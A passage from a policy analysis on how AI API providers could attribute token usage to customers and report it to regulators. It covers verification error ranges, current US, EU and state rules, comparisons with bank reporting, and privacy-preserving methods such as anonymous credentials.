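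A regulator should therefore ask for a separate error range for the customers it is most concerned about. The provider can check more blocks from groups in which false names seem likely, then give those blocks less weight when it estimates the total. This still relies on staff recognising false names. If a relay's account has a real person's ID and ordinary-looking requests, staff may mark it as correct, and the top of the range will be too low.

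Ansari's taxonomy points to the same weakness. He found that 15 of its 20 mechanisms have a commercial basis, meaning that a major provider already has the underlying technology in production. That doesn't mean they work against someone determined to get round them. Users and deployers, two of his four adversary roles, are relevant to token accounting and account identity. Deployers are the companies that run a model or build it into a service for others.

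| Adversary | Capability | Token accounting | Account identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Low | Adequate | Adequate |
| User | Medium | Adequate | Partial |
| User | High | Adequate | Inadequate |
| Deployer | Low | Inadequate | Adequate |
| Deployer | Medium | Partial | Partial |
| Deployer | High | Inadequate | Inadequate |

The ratings for users fit the distillation cases well. Even a state-backed user can't easily change the provider's meter, so the token count stays reliable, but such a user can get accounts in other people's names. Anthropic could count 16 million exchanges exactly but still had to work out who was behind them. A state-level deployer can avoid both mechanisms by running models on its own machines. None of the 20 mechanisms is rated adequate against that adversary, and 17 are rated inadequate.

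Ansari rates token accounting as more effective against a deployer of medium capability than against one of low capability, which is odd because a stronger adversary should be at least as hard to stop. This may be a slip, or Ansari may have had different kinds of deployer in mind.

These ratings are one author's judgements, not the results of experiments. A second person re-rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed exactly on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two. Ansari reports an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect, but the score falls to 0.53 if a near miss counts as a complete disagreement. The second person rated only how ready the mechanisms were, so the adversary ratings in the table are Ansari's alone. A provider could test some of these ratings by hiring a team to open accounts under agreed false names, then counting how many its staff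 trace back to the team. This would also give the provider a catch rate measured on cases it didn't already know about.

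## Reporting usage to regulators and protecting privacy

Once a provider has estimated how reliable its usage records are, it could report them to a regulator. US federal law, the EU's AI Act, and the frontier AI laws of California and New York do not currently require providers to regularly report how much each API customer uses. Anyone who wants such reports also has to answer people who consider the underlying logs a form of surveillance.

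### What a provider could hand over

Totals by sector or country would reveal the least about individual customers. A government could use them to see whether hospitals are adopting AI, or how much of a provider's compute serves foreign companies. But relays would distort the country totals. Sector totals would be even harder to get right, because customers describe their own business, and an aggregator would count as a software company whatever its customers did.

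A regulator could use a list of customers above a threshold to see who depends most on a model and whom to contact if the model turned out to be dangerous. The list would work best for large, openly identified businesses. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes a Chinese wholesaler, Chatfire, that supplies credentials to more than 70 smaller relays and handles over $1 million of API usage a day. A business of that size would stand out on most lists if it used one account, but it might not appear if it spread its usage over thousands.

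A suspicious activity report would describe a particular account or group of accounts and the evidence against it, such as a shared payment card. A regulator that received reports from three providers might notice the same card in all of them. A provider should investigate before filing, because most automated flags may concern honest customers.

Finally, a provider can answer lawful requests about a named account. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets investigators subpoena a customer's name, address, connection times and means of payment from the services it covers. They normally need a warrant for content. These requests don't expose other customers' data, but they work only if investigators already suspect someone and the provider still has the records.

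### A sample report

Suppose a regulator wants a monthly entry for every customer whose requests take more than 10^21 FLOP. The translation app with 100,000 users would qualify, since its 10 billion tokens take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP on a model with 100 billion active parameters. Its entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Company name and registration number | Verified against a public register |
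| Country of registration | Ireland | Verified against the same register |
| Representative | One director | Verified with government ID |
| Beneficial owners | Two people | Declared by the customer |
| Purpose | Translation for the public | Declared by the customer |
| Tokens | 8 billion input, 2 billion output | Metered by the provider and matched to the invoice |
| Model | Name and version | Recorded by the provider |
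| Compute | 2 × 10^21 FLOP | Calculated from the tokens and the model's size |
| End users | 100,000 identifiers | Supplied by the app |
| Heaviest end user | 4 billion tokens | Metered, but grouped by the app's identifiers |
| End users' countries | Unknown | The app doesn't send them |
| Confidence in attribution | Doubtful | Judged by the provider's staff |

The provider has checked only the first three entries against an outside source. The token count is probably accurate too, but the regulator would be relying on the provider's meter. The purpose is whatever the customer typed into a form, so officials who sorted customers by purpose would be relying on unchecked claims. Anyone who copies the figures into a spreadsheet therefore needs to keep the "basis" column with them.

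The provider would also have to correct old entries. Fenwick queried its April bill on 12 May, so a report filed on 5 May would have attributed the stranger's 600 million tokens to Fenwick. The provider could file provisional figures after one month and final ones after six, with the estimated range of misattributed compute on the front page.

### What the law requires now

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Regular reports on API customers' usage |
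|---|---|---|
| US cloud KYC rule | Proposed in January 2024, not final | Not required |
| US remote-access rule | In force since 19 November | Not required |
| Remote Access Security Act | Through the House, not the Senate | Not required |
| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | Government policy | Not required |
| EU AI Act | In force, with some duties still to come | Not required |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Not required |
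| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not required |

The American cloud rule came closest to the scheme that Egan and Heim proposed in 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, set it out in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would have made cloud companies collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and network addresses. It would also have made them verify the identities of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, and make their foreign resellers do the same. The bureau left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome. OpenAI's ID check for API organisations is stricter in that respect.

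The proposal probably would not have covered an ordinary model API. It defined the regulated service as one that provides basic computing resources and lets customers run software "that is not predefined". A customer who sends a question to Claude can't replace it with another program. But the bureau also said its definition included every service in which customers pay for access to hardware they don't control, such as content delivery networks. On that reading, a model API might qualify. The trade group i2Coalition (2024) objected that the definition had no coherent scope. API tools that let customers run their own code on a provider's servers would make the boundary even less clear.

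The Commerce Department's proposed rule would also have required cloud companies to report foreign customers' large AI training runs. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) expected final rules by the end of 2024. However, Digital Policy Alert records no step after the consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The reporting requirement and the duties for foreign resellers came from the October 2023 executive order on AI, which the government has since revoked. The other identity checks came from a January 2021 order, so Commerce could still return to them.

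ITIF, a technology think tank, shared the government's aim but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that flaws in the proposals would make them ineffective. Some earlier commenters had told the bureau that malicious users were skilled enough to avoid identity checks.

The government has since concentrated on chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that give companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo access to a significant amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 Nvidia H100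 chips would exceed the limit, and notes that the rule's text doesn't cover data centres inside the United States.

One rule requires chip sellers to find out who uses the data centres they supply and who owns those customers. It also covers access through an intermediary, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A separate January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires buyers of certain chips exported to China to have know-your-customer procedures that prevent unauthorised remote access. Neither requirement amounts to reporting on a model API's customers.

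The November rule could still affect some API providers indirectly. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that using remote access to train or supply models for restricted companies also requires a licence. A provider running models in a foreign data centre might therefore need to know how much of its capacity serves Chinese-owned customers.

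The limit is high compared with the known distillation campaigns. Running at 10 to 40 per cent of peak speed, 758 H100s could process about 1 to 4 trillion tokens a month on a model with 100 billion active parameters. Anthropic's three cases totalled an estimated 80 billion tokens.

It isn't settled whether the bureau has the power to make all of these rules. It had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the bureau also didn't count it as an export when foreigners used software on an American server but couldn't download it. Most model APIs work this way. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had asked Congress for more authority and then issued the rule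 without getting it.

The Remote Access Security Act would provide that authority by letting the bureau license remote access to controlled items. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported that it had not passed the Senate as of mid-November. Even if the bill passes, providers would have to report API usage only if the bureau wrote a rule requiring it. The House committee wants to go further and treat remote access to a model's capabilities like an export, which would make the identity of API customers directly relevant to export law.

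In its NSTM-4 memorandum, the White House accused Chinese companies of distillation. The memorandum went to the heads of government departments on 23 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). The Next Web describes it as committing the government to share intelligence with AI companies. A later memorandum relies on "willing private-sector companies", according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

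The policy institute IAPS argues in *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) that NSTM-4 needs specific ways to hold distillers accountable. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), a House bill would require assessments of distillation attacks and a public list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions. These measures are meant to target people who copy models, not to record everyone's usage.

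Under the EU's AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. They don't have to report how much compute their customers use. The number of users does matter when the Commission decides whether a model has systemic risk, because Annex XIII of the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users there. Article 91 lets the Commission request information it needs to check compliance, so it might see some usage records during an investigation.

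California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York has already opened its register, which lists developers but not their customers. Under California's definition, 600 million stolen tokens on Fenwick's account wouldn't by themselves count as a critical incident, because the definition concerns harms such as deaths, catastrophic risks and loss of control over a model.

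### The comparison with banks

Since the 1970s, American banks have reported cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. They have also filed suspicious activity reports in their present form since 1996. In the 2023 financial year, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million cash transaction reports from banks and other businesses.

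The US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) and found that more than 72 per cent had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. This figure doesn't show how much crime the reports prevented, and investigators might have found some of the same evidence another way.

The same study estimated that compliance cost 11 banks between about $14,000 and $21 million each in 2018. These costs were about 2 per cent of operating expenses at the smallest banks but less than 1 per cent at the three largest. A similar duty for model APIs might be affordable for OpenAI but difficult for a small company hosting open-weight models.

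There are so many cash reports partly because the reporting threshold stayed at $10,000 while prices rose. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $73,000 by 2023. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement had looked up only about 5 per cent of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023.

A fixed FLOP threshold could quickly become outdated. A customer that uses a tenth of the threshold today and triples its use every year will cross it in just over two years. A regulator could instead ask for the 200 largest customers, or the smallest group that accounts for half the provider's compute. Either would keep the list manageable as usage grows, though customers would know which companies' usage they had to stay below to avoid being reported.

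Suspicious activity reports also multiplied because a bank can face a heavy fine for missing a suspicious customer but seldom suffers for reporting an innocent one. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) showed that larger fines can make banks report so many weak suspicions that the authorities struggle to find the important ones.

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) reports that 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the banks that tracked the outcomes, a median of 4 per cent of reports led to an enquiry from law enforcement. That figure leaves out reports that investigators used without contacting the bank, and the institute represents banks and wanted lighter rules.

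AI providers would face the same temptation to over-report. The detector in the earlier example flagged 14,450 accounts, of which 9,950 were honest. If the law punished only missed cases, the provider's safest choice would be to report every flagged account. A regulator could reduce over-reporting by requiring a short statement of evidence with each report, telling providers which reports proved useful, and not penalising reasonable decisions against filing.

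Compute also differs from money in that a provider has already delivered the answers by the time it reports a distillation campaign, while money that a bank reports may still be in an account where a court can freeze it.

### The privacy objections

Many people who object to prompt logs consider prompts private communications. People ask models about an illness, a divorce or a possible complaint against their employer, and may write things they have told nobody else. If providers keep these prompts in case an investigator needs them, they are watching millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything.

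Critics made a similar objection to the American government's bulk collection of phone records, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) found that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after those revelations. Other events may have contributed, but the result suggests that people can avoid lawful reading because they think someone is watching. They might avoid asking a model lawful questions for the same reason.

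Foreign customers also worry about reporting to another country's government. Allison and Triolo wrote that lingering resentment over the Snowden revelations would affect European views of the American cloud rule, and that French experts had warned President Macron about the rule's effect on privacy and trade secrets. They suggested that developers report to their own governments, which could then share selected information. That might reassure a French company, but each government would have data on only part of a multinational customer's usage.

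Identity checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others, such as dissidents who fear that a foreign company's records might leak, have a passport but good reason not to show it. A provider's promise never to read prompts doesn't help people who can't open an account.

The law offers little guidance on balancing these interests. Ansari concludes that the legal arrangements for monitoring inference are less developed than the technology.

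### Counting compute without reading prompts

The most direct reply to the surveillance objection is to report quantities without the text. A regulator can learn that the translation app used 10 billion tokens without seeing any of the translated text. This removes most of the sensitive material, but the counts can still be revealing. If a law firm's usage triples in the week before two of its clients merge, someone with daily figures might guess what the firm was working on. Monthly figures would reveal much less.

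Combining customers' usage into a single total protects them further, provided that no customer dominates the total. Suppose the shipbuilding sector uses 10 billion tokens in a month, of which the largest shipyard uses 9 billion and its main rival 800 million. The rival can subtract its own use from the published total and learn that the largest yard used no more than 9.2 billion, about 2 per cent above the true figure. Statistical agencies routinely withhold totals like this or merge them with another sector's.

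A regulator could also add random noise to totals before publishing them. Under differential privacy, the noise has to be large enough to hide whether any one customer is in the data:

typical error = most that one customer can add to the total ÷ ε

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection but adds more noise. If one customer can contribute at most 1 trillion tokens and ε is 1, the typical error is 1 trillion tokens. That is 1 per cent of a national total of 100 trillion, but 100 times the shipbuilders' entire use. The method therefore suits large totals but is useless for small sectors with a few heavy users, unless the regulator caps how much of each customer's use it counts.

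Pseudonyms keep individual figures while hiding names, but an ordinary pseudonym doesn't show whether two accounts belong to the same person. An anonymous credential can show this without revealing who the person is:

1. An issuer checks a customer's passport and gives each person only one credential.
2. The customer's device chooses a secret number, and the issuer signs it without seeing it.
3. Each month, the device combines the secret with the provider's name and the date to make a pseudonym. It proves that the pseudonym comes from a signed secret without revealing the secret.
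4. The provider records the customer's tokens under that pseudonym.

If one person opened 20 accounts with a provider, all 20 would have the same pseudonym that month, so the provider could add up their usage. The pseudonym would be different at another provider or in another month, so nobody could use it to track the person across providers or over time. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch et al., 2006) describes an older, related system that lets people log in anonymously a fixed number of times in each period and identifies anyone who exceeds the limit.

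Using a different pseudonym for each provider protects customers, but it would stop a regulator from adding up their use across providers. The device could use the regulator's name instead of the provider's when it makes the pseudonym, but then all the providers could recognise the same person. Someone could also lend or sell a credential, as recruits already sell verified identities to relays. People without a passport would still be excluded unless the issuer accepted other evidence, such as a statement from a school or an employer.

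Anonymous credentials are therefore more promising for individuals than for the largest business customers, whose names a regulator would probably want anyway.

### When the provider keeps no text

Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, have zero-retention contracts, which bar the provider from storing their prompts and replies after answering a request. These contracts protect people whose information the customer must keep confidential. The provider still has token counts and payment records, so it could produce most of the sample report.

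Such a contract makes a disputed attribution harder to investigate. If Fenwick had one, then on 12 May the provider would have none of the stranger's prompts, instead of about two thirds of them. The provider could still correct the total if Fenwick's own logs showed that its server had sent only 20 million of April's 620 million tokens. But nobody could read the prompts to learn whether the stranger had been writing software or collecting training data.

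Zero retention also prevents investigators from searching old prompts for a newly recognised pattern. If a provider discovers a distillation campaign in June, it can't check whether zero-retention accounts sent the same prompts in April. Such an account would be very useful to a relay, so a provider has good reason to identify the owners before granting one.

A court order can't recover content that a provider never stored. In May 2025, the court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats and API content that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explained that the order didn't affect API customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had never stored their content. The case supports both sides of the argument, because it showed ordinary users that a court could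 override a promise to delete their data, and it left investigators with no content to examine from the customers who were most careful about privacy.

A provider could store a hash of each prompt, made with a secret key, instead of the prompt itself. If another company later supplied a prompt from a known campaign, the provider could test whether a customer had sent it. Changing one character of the prompt would defeat the test. The provider could also still check whether a customer had sent any particular prompt, so a hospital might reasonably decide that this isn't zero retention.

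### Who checks the provider

The provider writes the report, holds the evidence and may lose business if the results look bad, so an outsider needs some way to check the report. None of the main candidate methods currently gives a regulator an independent account of which customer used how much compute.

Financial auditors come fairly close to checking who used the tokens. API revenue depends on metered tokens, so an auditor has reason to compare usage records with invoices and payments. But the auditor mainly wants to know whether the revenue is genuine. If Fenwick pays its bill, the revenue is valid even when the contractor's other client used most of the tokens. Security audits check other things, such as whether the company controls access to its systems.

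An audit of attribution would have to go further. The auditor could repeat the provider's check of random token blocks, but should contact the customers directly so that the provider can't choose who replies. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked whether cloud companies should undergo external or internal audits of their customer checks, but never settled the question in a final rule.

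Outside evaluators now have unusually close access to two leading AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

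These evaluators specialise in how models behave and how to control them, and none appears to have published an audit of customers' usage. Adding such audits to their agreements with providers would be simpler than arranging access for a new group of outsiders. But the evaluators would need people who understand payments and fraud, and a provider might redact its customers' names. A regulator could receive the names separately and let the evaluators publish only the error rate.

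With hardware attestation, the chip produces a signed record of which program ran, so an auditor wouldn't have to rely on the provider's account. None of the four providers that Ansari examined offers this through its model API yet. If that program also counted the tokens used by each key, an auditor could confirm that Fenwick's key had used 620 million tokens on a particular model, but would still have to ask Fenwick whether the requests were its own.
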